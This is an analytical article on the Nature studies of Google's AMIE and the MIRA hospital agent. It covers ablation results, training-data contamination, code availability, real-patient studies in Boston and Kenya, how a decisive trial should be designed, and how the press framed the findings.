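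Finding the source of AMIE's lead over the doctors requires a comparison with its own base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a newer model. With drug information, the base model alone scored about 63.5% on the whole test, against 57.0% for the doctors and 65.3% for AMIE. It therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of AMIE's lead, although its task was easier because the team gave it the right drug label, while AMIE had to find one. Without drug information, the base model did no better than the doctors, so AMIE's lead came entirely from what Google had added. Xing's inference is therefore mostly right for answers given with drug information and mostly wrong for answers given without it.

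No model got much above 76% on the US questions, and the gaps between the best models are small. The questions the models missed may be very hard, but some may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, since only one pharmacist chose the answer to each question. RxQA may no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### Two readings of the models' age

Oliver suggested that, given the delay in publication, AMIE and MIRA "may be even more capable" on current models, in which case the published results would understate what such systems can do. The Decoder thinks a specialised system mainly makes up for the weaknesses of its base model and loses its value as stronger models arrive.

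Google's data support both. In the simulated consultations, Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's two agents produced appropriate plans in 93.7% of visits, compared with 72.3% for the version of AMIE in the main study. Oliver is right that an updated AMIE would be better, so the results understate what AI can do in these tests. But plain Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 95.0%, so the agents did not improve its plans, and the results overstate how much the performance depends on AMIE.

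For MIRA, Oliver's suggestion is only a reasonable guess. The Decoder notes that the MIRA study has no comparable experiment, so it doesn't show how much of MIRA's accuracy came from GPT-4o and o1-preview and how much from the planning instructions. Midhun Parakkal Unni found the results of the two studies "not unexpected" given the performance of current language models, which also suggests that much of the systems' success came from the base models.

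Even the "newer" models in Google's experiments date from 2025. They already scored close to the maximum on many criteria, so testing an even newer model in the same simulation would reveal little. Harder cases, or human raters with a finer scale, would be more informative.

Jorge Reis-Filho, who leads AI for science innovation at the drug company AstraZeneca, stressed almost the opposite of The Decoder's point. In a LinkedIn post carried by OncoDaily's *Jorge Reis-Filho*, he congratulated the MIRA team and wrote that "the frontier is about framing, scaffolding, tools" and thorough testing. His evidence was that a university group and one of the largest technology companies had independently reached similar conclusions.

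That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both teams used models of about the same age and needed scaffolding to get the most out of them, so their agreement shows only that scaffolding worked with those models. Google's own ablation tested more directly whether scaffolding still matters, and found that it doesn't for management plans.

Reis-Filho's point about tools is stronger, and The Decoder partly shares it. Its article notes that even strong models do better on complex tasks when coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex give them tools, context and memory. It also singles out MIRA's connection to hospital software as something better models would not make obsolete.

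Kather's team explains in the supplement that MIRA sends its orders to the hospital's server as FHIR requests with standard medical codes. A more capable model would probably choose better tests, but it would still need a similar way to order them.

The connection can also make a model safer. Referee 3 of the MIRA study praised restricting the system to a fixed set of tests and drugs because this limits its ability to make things up. A model cannot order a blood test that is missing from the catalogue, though it might confidently describe one in a chat.

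Other parts of MIRA's scaffolding may become outdated, as AMIE's did. The planning instructions tell it which kinds of blood values to request and which scans are more accurate, and a newer model may not need this advice. Replacing the model would also require new tests, because the same scaffolding can affect two models differently. In Google's experiment, adding the Mx Agent to a basic prompt raised the share of appropriate plans by nine percentage points on AMIE's trained model, but by less than three on plain Gemini 1.5 Flash.

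In the post that Reis-Filho shared, Kather wrote that before hospitals can use such agents, they have to repair their digital infrastructure and make sure that they "still have access to the underlying LLMs". MIRA depends on models that OpenAI controls and can withdraw, so a hospital that had spent a year testing MIRA on one model might have to repeat the tests on another.

### Contamination

Newer models also worsen the older problem of test cases appearing in training data. MIRA's cases come from MIMIC-IV, which covers patients from 2008 to 2019 and has long been available to researchers. If the records were in GPT-4o's training data, MIRA may have recognised some cases instead of working them out.

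Most of the simulation's flaws affected both MIRA and the doctors, but this one would help only MIRA, so it could inflate MIRA's lead over the specialists as well as its accuracy figures.

In the second round, Referee 1 of the MIRA study suggested testing the system on several thousand more cases, especially ones from outside MIMIC-IV that GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen in training. Kather's team declined, noting that its 574 cases were already more than in related studies, such as the 159 in an earlier test of AMIE. Referee 1 accepted this but replied that it made disclosure more important, and asked the team to state that contamination was possible and that the results might be "an upper bound rather than true generalization to unseen cases".

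The team added such a statement to the paper's limitations, though it considers contamination unlikely. Researchers must register, complete training and sign an agreement before they can download MIMIC-IV, so a program that collects text from the open web should not find it. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o was trained on the complete database. Extracts are harder to rule out, since a researcher may have posted some records by mistake or against the rules, and OpenAI does not disclose its training sources.

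Unni described another route, in which the model had read published papers that used MIMIC-IV. This is more likely, because such papers are easy to find, but it would probably help the model less. A paper may describe the database's typical patients or reproduce a few cases, but it will rarely contain the notes of hundreds of individuals. Unni added that many real cases resemble earlier ones, so familiarity with old cases might sometimes be useful in practice too.

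MIRA's behaviour gives no obvious sign that it had memorised the records. It ordered only half of the recorded blood tests and got about a quarter of the pneumonia and urinary tract infection cases wrong. A model that had memorised the records should have done better on both. But MIRA could have learned the diagnosis in some cases without the other details, so this does not rule out a smaller effect from memorisation.

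Running MIRA on records that no outsider could have obtained before OpenAI trained the model would be a much better test. The 80 extra admission cases cannot be used for this because Kather's team wrote them from MIMIC-IV templates. If MIRA were much less accurate on private records from another hospital, the cause could be contamination or differences between the hospitals. Researchers could separate the two by having doctors work through the new cases as well.

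Alfonso Valencia called contamination "a typical and serious problem" and did not limit the remark to MIRA. The risk seems smaller for AMIE's main study, because clinicians in Canada and India prepared the scenarios for Google's team. But four of the ten conditions in the practice scenarios, including asthma and high blood pressure, also appear in the main study, where they account for eight of the 100 scenarios. The patients differ, and eight scenarios are too few to change the overall result much.

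### What outsiders can rerun

Valencia mainly argued that nobody can be certain of such results until other researchers have used the systems. The two studies differ sharply in how far they allow this, though MIRA did not look open at first. In the first round of review, Referee 1 called the missing code "the most significant barrier to the credibility of this work" and described the system as a black box. Referee 4 received an attachment but found only the prompts in it.

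Kather's team replied that it had submitted the complete code with the manuscript, but that the material had not reached the referees. It had kept the code off the open web because the documentation listed the eight diseases, and the team was about to recruit the board-certified group, who were not supposed to know them. That is a convincing reason for withholding it from the public. The referees received the code in the next round. Referee 2 skimmed it, and Referee 4 later reviewed it and found "no obvious mistake", but neither mentions running it.

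The code is now on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. It includes the simulated record system, the patient agent, MIRA, the scoring and statistics scripts, and a list of the exact software versions. Researchers with access to MIMIC-IV can therefore rerun the cases, change the patient agent or replace GPT-4o with a newer model. An exact repeat also requires OpenAI to keep offering the original models. Repeating the comparison with doctors would take more effort, since researchers would have to find new doctors to work through hundreds of cases.

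Google has not released AMIE's code or trained model, and Valencia objected to this. Google says it withheld the model and part of its training data because they are commercial. The referees could use the system through a private web link, which most readers will not have. Referee 1 found it slow and clunky, and said it asked so many questions that it reminded them of "a medical student without diagnostic abilities".

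The same referee was uneasy about the doctors' performance. During the review, Google's team supplied the full conversations for only two of its scenarios. In one, on rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions. The referee showed the conversation to colleagues, who were also concerned. One poor consultation is weak evidence about 21 doctors, but if it was typical, AMIE's lead over them would be less impressive.

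Referee 1 also worried about errors in AMIE's hidden reasoning. In its notes on a patient with depression, AMIE suggested explaining the warning signs of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The mistake did not appear in the final plan. The referee asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer. Two versions later, the referee still did not consider the matter resolved.

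Google's team eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including the 20 used for practice, along with AMIE's responses. Referee 1 then dropped the remaining objections. Other specialists can now re-rate AMIE's answers and look for hidden errors, and other developers can test their own systems on the same cases. But neither group can ask AMIE a new question or see how it handles a different patient.

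Researchers could also try to rebuild much of AMIE, because Google's supplement contains the prompts for both agents. Their version would lack AMIE's extra medical training, but that may matter less than it seems. In the ablation, plain Gemini 1.5 Flash with the two additions averaged slightly higher than the trained version (89.3% against 87.4%), although it was worse at taking histories.

Google's team has put half of RxQA, the 300 US questions, online, and researchers have to ask the publisher of the British formulary for the rest. Anyone can now check the scores of general models on the US half. But public questions and scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, so developers who use them will increasingly face the same doubt the MIRA team faced with MIMIC-IV.

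## Evidence from real patients

Most of the people who commented on the two studies called for tests on real patients. Ignacio Miranda Gómez and Alfonso Valencia told Science Media Centre Spain that hospitals need prospective studies with real patients before they can use such systems, and Valencia noted that the law already requires this of any medical technology. However, Referee 2 accepted in the MIRA study's review file that testing on real patients "would likely constitute a new study entirely".

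Some evidence from real patients existed before the *Nature* papers, and more has appeared since. It covers AMIE and a tool for clinicians in Kenya that runs on GPT-4o, one of MIRA's base models. MIRA itself appears to have no published results with real patients.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Xing wrote that the AMIE team's previous study involved real patients, that doctors in it produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE, and that the *Nature* paper does not address this. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the previous study, a joint project of Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

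Between April and November 2025, patients with an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended the appointment. Every patient used AMIE, so the study has no group that received ordinary care alone.

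The task was quite different from the one in *Nature*.

| | *Nature* study | Boston study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors playing 100 scripted scenarios | 98 adults with one main complaint |
| AMIE's task | Manage an illness over several visits | Interview the patient once, before an appointment |
| Base model | Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later 2.5 Flash, without extra medical training |
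| How the doctors worked | By text chat, with guidelines to consult | In person or by telehealth, with the patient's record and usually AMIE's transcript |
| AMIE's management plan | AMIE discussed it with the patient | The researchers stored it, and neither patient nor doctor saw it |

Eight physicians later compared AMIE's stored plans with the plans in the patients' records, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, or in the quality of the lists of possible diagnoses. They rated the doctors' plans significantly higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

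Xing therefore describes the result correctly, but the remark that the new paper "goes back to" simulation is true only of the order of publication. A draft of the *Nature* paper had been public since March 2025, a month before the Boston study began. Google's team added a reference to the Boston study in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The supplement reports that AMIE's plans were similar to the doctors' in appropriateness and safety, but leaves out practicality and cost, the only two ratings on which either side had a clear lead.

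Brodeur's team attributes the doctors' lead to having more information. The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and see what AMIE had already found. AMIE had only the chat, so it considered a wider range of diagnoses and proposed more investigation. This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because no version of AMIE had access to the records.

AMIE had a large lead on first-visit plans in the *Nature* study, where doctors had to type to actors, but no lead in Boston, where doctors saw patients in their usual way. This fits the suspicion that text chat made the doctors in the simulation look worse than they are, but it doesn't prove it, because the task, the base model and the doctors' access to information also changed.

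The ratings call for some caution because all eight evaluators co-authored the study and the blinding was imperfect. The evaluators guessed which answer came from AMIE in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

AMIE's diagnostic accuracy is also hard to interpret. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and had ranked it first in 55 (56%). But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgement. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before making that judgement, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis it was scored against. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in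 the 46 confirmed by a test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the unconfirmed cases may have been easier to diagnose.

### Safety and trust in the Boston study

A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm and a patient's distress. None of the 100 completed chats met these criteria. With so few patients, the true rate of such chats could be as high as about 3%.

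In the first version of the study, Brodeur's team lists three occasions when a supervisor had to add something. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, and according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Without a supervisor, those patients would have had to wait up to five days, until their appointment, for the missing advice.

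Clinic staff had already screened out patients they judged to need emergency care, so the study has no data on whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed English as their main language and a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

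Real patients rated AMIE's conversation less favourably than actors had in earlier studies, although most ratings were still good. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Brodeur's team suggests that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors. Actors have no private medical information at stake, which may explain why real patients' ratings differed most from theirs on trust. Patients' general attitudes to AI nevertheless improved after the chat and remained more positive after the appointment.

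The doctors were mostly positive. They returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they called it helpful for preparation 33 times, unhelpful four times and somewhat harmful once. Google announced the *Lancet* publication in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The support for that title comes largely from interviews, in which doctors said that patients arrived better prepared and that they built rapport faster. Without a comparison group, the study can't establish that AMIE caused any improvement.

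### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

In reviewing the MIRA study, Referee 2 wrote that the field had moved on to more realistic simulations such as AMIE's or, "even better", to real-world deployments such as OpenAI's work with Penda Health. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship.

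The tool, AI Consult, does much less than MIRA. It checks clinicians' notes but never talks to patients or orders anything, and the clinician makes every decision. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, GPT-4o reviews the notes and returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician may open, and red marks a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

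*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool in 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes. The study gives the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The approximate error rates below are calculated from these two figures.

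| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to prevent one error | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The improvement is large in absolute terms, partly because errors were common to begin with. Nearly half of the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error. A similar tool would probably prevent fewer errors among experienced hospital specialists like those in the MIRA study.

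The physicians judged the notes rather than the visits, which is a problem because the tool reviews those same notes. A clinician who receives a red warning about a missing detail may go back and ask the patient, or may write down something already discussed, which improves the record without changing the care. This probably affects history-taking most, which had the largest relative improvement. It is less likely to explain a corrected diagnosis or a cancelled antibiotic.

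Korom's team also had language models check the visits for errors, and the models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% in the physicians'. This gap is a reason for caution about studies that rely only on automated judges, as Google's experiments with AMIE's components did.

The tool did not clearly benefit patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Employees of OpenAI and Penda led the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

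### The randomised trial

Nine days after the MIRA and AMIE papers appeared, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial is the strongest evidence so far on whether such a tool helps patients. All seven Science Media Centre respondents wrote their comments before its results were published.

The trial took place in 16 Penda clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, according to ReachMD, a medical education service. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports better clinical decisions, but no significant change in short-term outcomes for the more than 9,600 patients. Antibiotic-related spending was lower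 with the tool.

The trial can't rule out that AI Consult prevents a fifth of treatment failures, or that it causes more of them. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. The true interval is probably wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

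Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that a trial in primary care would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. With 100,000 patients, the smallest change a trial could detect with reasonable certainty would be a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Similarities among each clinician's patients would increase the number needed.

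A 14-day measure can also miss important benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognize its significance, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent the child home, the mistake might well have taken more than two weeks to show. One story can't establish how often the tool helps, but it shows why a trial needs longer follow-up for serious diseases.

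The two Penda studies suggest that fewer errors in scored decisions do not necessarily lead to healthier patients, at least not quickly or in large enough numbers for a trial of this size to detect. This matters for MIRA and AMIE because their main results are also scores for decisions, and those decisions did not affect any real patients.

### The *Science* study

Science Media Centre Spain presented the *Nature* results as consistent with a study that *Science* published in April 2026. Miranda described the three systems as successive generations, saying that AMIE interviews patients like a physician, the model in the *Science* study reasons like one and MIRA works like one.

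*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) was an early version of the *Science* study, released more than a year earlier. Peter Brodeur also led the Boston study of AMIE. The published version tested OpenAI's o1, the successor to the o1-preview model in MIRA, in six experiments with more than 100 physicians. Five used written cases. In the sixth, the model and physicians gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients, using text from their records. The model did not speak to the patients or affect their care.

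*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the results in a supplementary table. With the information available at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3%. This difference of nine patients could, by a rough calculation, be due to chance. The gaps were much larger on the written cases, such as 89% to 34% for management decisions.

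The *Science* study therefore has much the same limitation as MIRA's. It supports the claim that language models reason well about written medical information, but it is not the kind of test on patients that Miranda and Valencia asked for. The lower accuracy is still informative, because MIRA reached 88% after questioning patients and receiving test results, and neither the model nor the physicians in the *Science* study came close to that with only triage information.

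### AMIE's next trials

In August 2026, Google announced a version of AMIE that holds live video consultations (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Video addresses Dominic Oliver's objection that text leaves out how patients speak and behave, but Google again tested the system in simulated settings.

The other project is a randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, before an ethics board had approved it. The plan is to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare AI with standard practice in virtual care. Google wrote on the day the *Nature* studies were published that it had launched the trial. No results appear to have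 been published by early December 2026.

This trial would include the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. The announcement gives neither the number of patients nor the main outcome, so it is too early to judge whether the trial could detect a benefit. The trial will also leave some questions unanswered because it takes place entirely online, without the hands-on examination that many patients need.

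### What a decisive trial would measure

Nature's *Medical AI has a measurement problem* (2026), published six weeks after the two studies, raises the question of how best to evaluate medical AI while the technology changes so quickly. The critics' objections suggest much of the answer, and the studies in Boston and Kenya show the practical difficulties.

A trial of AMIE could measure patient outcomes such as recovery, unplanned return visits and serious diagnoses missed at the first visit. A trial of MIRA could also measure deaths, complications and the time until patients receive the right treatment. Bad outcomes are more common in emergency departments than in primary care, so a trial in an emergency department might need fewer patients, but a mistake by the system would also put them in more danger.

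Size is the main obstacle. Researchers usually have to randomise clinicians rather than patients, since a doctor who learns from the system with one patient may treat the next one differently. This reduces the amount of information that each patient adds. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. The Kenyan trial had about 93 patients per clinician. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1.92, and 9,600 patients would provide as much information as 5,000 independent ones. Recruiting more clinicians would help more than adding patients for each one.

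Because measuring outcomes requires such large trials, researchers will probably also have to count errors. They should judge these from recordings of visits or from later diagnoses, not only from notes that the AI system helped to write. They also need to count harmful errors separately, because a high accuracy score doesn't show that a model is safe. The supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment cites NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their scores on other AI and medical knowledge tests only moderately predicted their safety.

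MIRA ordered more blood tests than doctors did, and AMIE's plans in Boston were less cost-effective than doctors' plans. A trial would have to include the cost of the tests, any follow-up they lead to, and the time staff spend supervising the system. In Boston, a board-certified physician watched each chat throughout. That was a sensible precaution, but a clinic that had to do the same would save little or no physician time.

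Most proposals for medical AI keep a doctor in charge, so the most useful comparison is between doctors with the system and doctors without it. The *Nature Medicine* supplement lists three earlier experiments that tested doctors with AI, doctors without it, and the AI alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
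| Management in five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first experiment, the AI on its own did far better than the doctors, yet doctors who could use it scored only two points higher than those without it. The models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, were older, and doctors may have become better at using such tools since then. Even so, MIRA's 10-point lead over specialists doesn't show how much those specialists would improve with its help.

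Doctors may also rely on the system too much. Supervisors in Boston worried about anchoring, in which a doctor sticks to the first diagnosis suggested. A trial could measure this by asking some doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, then checking how often they abandon a correct answer. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. They may have improved, or learned what to write to avoid a warning. Researchers could find out by switching the tool off for some of them and judging their visits from recordings.

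A trial that again excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental illness would not answer Oliver's question about people whose problems fall outside the tested conditions. Researchers could include such patients more safely by first running MIRA in an emergency department where it would receive each result as it arrived, but its orders would not be carried out. This would avoid relying on records written with hindsight, though MIRA would still depend on the questions staff asked.

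The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do when a newer model becomes available. Brodeur's team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses had become too slow, so its results combine two versions of AMIE. A large trial may take years, so keeping one model throughout would make the result clear but possibly outdated. A trial that allowed updates would need enough patients on each version to show whether one was less safe.

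## Whether the systems could replace doctors

None of the named experts who commented on the *Nature* studies thought that MIRA or AMIE was ready for the clinic. The Financial Times accurately reported that developers and independent experts had warned that the tests were controlled simulations and did not show readiness for clinical use. This warning was about the evidence available in June 2026. Some experts also argued that such systems should work only under a doctor's supervision, and some coverage implied that they could never replace doctors.

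A successful trial could show that a system was ready, but it would not necessarily show how much supervision the system needs or whether patients should always have a human doctor.

### Readiness for the clinic

Both teams accept that their systems are not ready. Google's team wrote that AMIE was "not ready for real-world translation" and that it still had to reduce hidden reasoning errors, according to the Financial Times.

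In comments for the Science Media Centre, Valencia described both systems as still in development and a long way from use in "complex, regulated systems such as hospitals". Valencia wants ethical oversight and the prospective studies that the law requires. Developers can provide both, so the objection does not rule out AI doctors in principle. Oliver set a similar condition and added that the systems must be fair. The *Nature* studies offer little evidence on fairness, and Kather's experiment with the simulated patients' sex was too small to be conclusive.

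Topol was more welcoming than most other commentators, calling the systems "a major step forward within the constraints of a simulation, not real medicine". Topol also wrote that it would not be surprising if some of the benefits carried over to actual practice. One reason for this optimism is AMIE's performance over several visits. By the third visit, AMIE's management plans scored 98% and the doctors' 81%, a large gap, though smaller than at the first visit. Topol also liked that MIRA, unlike many American doctors, has no financial incentive to order tests or procedures.

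One of Topol's examples shows how AMIE could be useful without replacing doctors. A doctor in the study wrote only that the patient should get an antibiotic. AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and the number of days, and added a check for penicillin allergy. A doctor who had already decided on an antibiotic could use AMIE's plan as a draft.

The study data and the results from Boston and Kenya support the experts' caution about the systems' readiness, since no trial has yet shown that either system improves patients' health.

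### Supervision by a doctor

Miranda told the Science Media Centre that current evidence points towards AI working with doctors rather than replacing them. In this arrangement, AI would take on analytical and administrative tasks and support decisions, while doctors would supervise, talk to patients, manage uncertainty and make the final decisions.

The *Nature* studies are not evidence for this arrangement, though it may be sensible. They tested doctors and AI systems only separately. The systems' weaknesses in the tests don't support Miranda's division of labour either. AMIE spent most of its test talking to patients, and MIRA made its own decisions about treatment and admission. If the simulated results held up in hospitals, they would support giving AI some of the tasks that Miranda reserves for doctors.

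Other evidence on whether supervision by doctors helps is mixed. In the three earlier experiments with written cases, doctors who used AI did better than doctors without it, but not better than the AI alone. A doctor may overrule a correct answer as well as a wrong one. But supervisors in Boston had to correct or add to a few of AMIE's chats, and doctors can also examine patients and notice things that never appear in text.

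Topol proposed testing supervision directly in a trial that compares patient outcomes under AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together. Topol does not expect it soon, because the models are improving quickly and such a large trial would be hard to fund and run. The trial would also face an ethical obstacle, because patients in the AI-only group would lack the supervision that most experts consider essential. An ethics board would probably want good evidence of safety first. Researchers could start with a condition in which mistakes are easy to reverse.

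Even that trial would not settle the whole argument, because some people want a doctor in charge so that a person is accountable when something goes wrong. That reason would apply even if supervision did not make care safer.

### The human aspects of care

Pope comes closest to saying that AI can never replace doctors. In a statement to the Science Media Centre, Pope calls replacement "unlikely" and attributes the stronger view to others, saying "many will contend" that these technologies "cannot substitute for the essential human aspects of care".

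Researchers can test part of this view by asking patients whether they felt listened to, understood the advice and trusted whoever gave it. So far, the patient actors have tended to prefer AMIE to the doctors, but many of the real patients in Boston did not trust it. Unni also pointed out that people may behave differently with an AI agent when their lives are at risk, which simulations may not capture.

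The rest of the question depends on values. Someone may believe that a patient with cancer should hear the diagnosis from another person, even if a chatbot would explain it more clearly and the patient would be equally satisfied. Higher diagnostic accuracy doesn't refute that belief. But the belief applies to only part of a doctor's work, and it isn't a reason to involve a doctor in every repeat prescription.

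"Replace" can also mean different things. A hospital might keep all its doctors and use AI for half of their tasks, or it might employ fewer doctors and have each one supervise more patients. In the second case, AI would replace some doctors even though every patient still had one. The *Nature* studies have no data on staffing, so predictions about jobs go beyond their findings.

### How the headlines framed the results

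Most outlets included the warning that the systems were not ready, but at very different points in their articles. The drug-industry news site pharmaphorum covered the story in *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV also published an article.

| Outlet | Main claim in the headline or opening | Where readers learn that the tests were simulations | On replacing doctors |
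|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | Two AIs "matched or beat doctors on diagnosis" | The headline | The studies do not show that doctors are obsolete |
| pharmaphorum | AI agents "can beat doctors" | The first sentence | Quotes Pope's full statement |
| Financial Times | AI tools "match or surpass doctors for advice" | The third paragraph | Quotes Kather on doctors' responsibility |
| Fakti.bg | AI is "already surpassing doctors" | The last paragraph | Human contact is indispensable |
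| NDTV | AI did as well as doctors, and sometimes better, on specific tasks | Nowhere | AI is not ready, and empathy and judgement are "uniquely human" |

The Next Web did the most to prevent misunderstanding. It put the lack of real patients in the headline and titled a later section "Why the headline oversells it". It still concluded, generously, that a machine in a simulator can now reason like a doctor. The scores show that MIRA and AMIE often reached good answers, but not necessarily that they reasoned as a doctor would.

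NDTV repeated the warning but left out the main reason for it, which is that a language model or actors played the patients. The article refers only to "controlled conditions" and "controlled environments", so a reader could easily conclude that AMIE had treated real people. It also describes empathy and ethical judgement as uniquely human strengths, as if these and the studies' limits were reasons for the same conclusion. Better studies could remove those limits without changing anyone's mind about empathy and ethical judgement.

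Fakti.bg made a similar leap. Its article opens by stating that algorithms "no longer simply assist doctors, but directly surpass them". It explains only at the end that the systems had clean, well-structured information, while doctors face confused and contradictory complaints. It concludes from this that live human contact is indispensable and that the systems are navigation tools rather than independent diagnosticians. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the opening. The systems' difficulty with messy information may also be temporary, so it is a weak basis for calling human contact indispensable.

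The headline in pharmaphorum is bolder than the article, which describes MIRA's overall accuracy as similar to that of both groups of doctors. That understates the result, since MIRA beat the specialists by 10 points. The article overstates another result by reporting that 99.8% of MIRA's medicine recommendations were correct. Topol specifies that this figure covers only whether each drug suited the patient's condition and was safe given their allergies, interactions and kidney function. The same sample of 468 prescriptions contained 34 wrong doses, units or routes.

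The Financial Times covered the systems' readiness well, but it also wrote that the studies suggest specialist health tools can give better medical advice than general consumer models. That conclusion is doubtful, because the results of AMIE's own medication test point the other way. The article quotes Xing's doubts about it near the end.

Coverage also blurred the difference between helping doctors and advising patients directly. NDTV did mention a large study in *Nature Medicine* in which AI models did well when tested alone, but members of the public who used them did not consistently make better medical decisions. A patient who uses an AI without a doctor still has to decide what to mention, whether to believe the answer and what to do next.

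### Autopilot or co-pilot

Kather compared AI agents to an aircraft's autopilot, saying they can take over routine tasks and relieve medical staff. But "ultimate responsibility will always remain with the physicians", Kather said in the press release. The Financial Times printed the comparison in full, while The Next Web shortened it to the heading "Autopilot, not replacement" and called this the likely future. Fakti.bg instead used the comparison of a car with driver assistance, in which the driver makes the final decision.

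The comparison with an autopilot fits some of MIRA's tasks better than others. It suits drafting a list of the drugs a patient takes at home, which is routine, tedious and easy to check, more than deciding whether someone with abdominal pain needs an operation. In the simulation, MIRA did both without a doctor, whereas an autopilot works under a pilot's supervision.

An autopilot also has to hand control back when it can no longer fly safely. MIRA would likewise need to recognise when a case is unusual and call a doctor in time. The study could provide little evidence about this ability because of how the team selected its cases. Researchers could easily test it by adding patients with rare diseases or contradictory results and counting how often MIRA asks for help.

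Miranda told the Science Media Centre that MIRA is probably the closest step yet to a true "clinical co-pilot". Miranda considers its slightly better diagnoses less important than its ability to turn reasoning into orders for tests, drugs, procedures and admissions. This is a good reason to single out MIRA, since a system that only talks leaves all that work to someone else. But it also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a bad order in a hospital's software may go straight to a nurse or a pharmacist, while a doctor has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it can do harm.

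A human co-pilot can question the captain's decisions and take over the controls. A doctor might want MIRA to do the same, for example by warning that a patient's symptoms don't fit the doctor's diagnosis. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan clinics, already works somewhat like this. MIRA's developers designed it to manage cases itself, and nobody has tested it as a second opinion.

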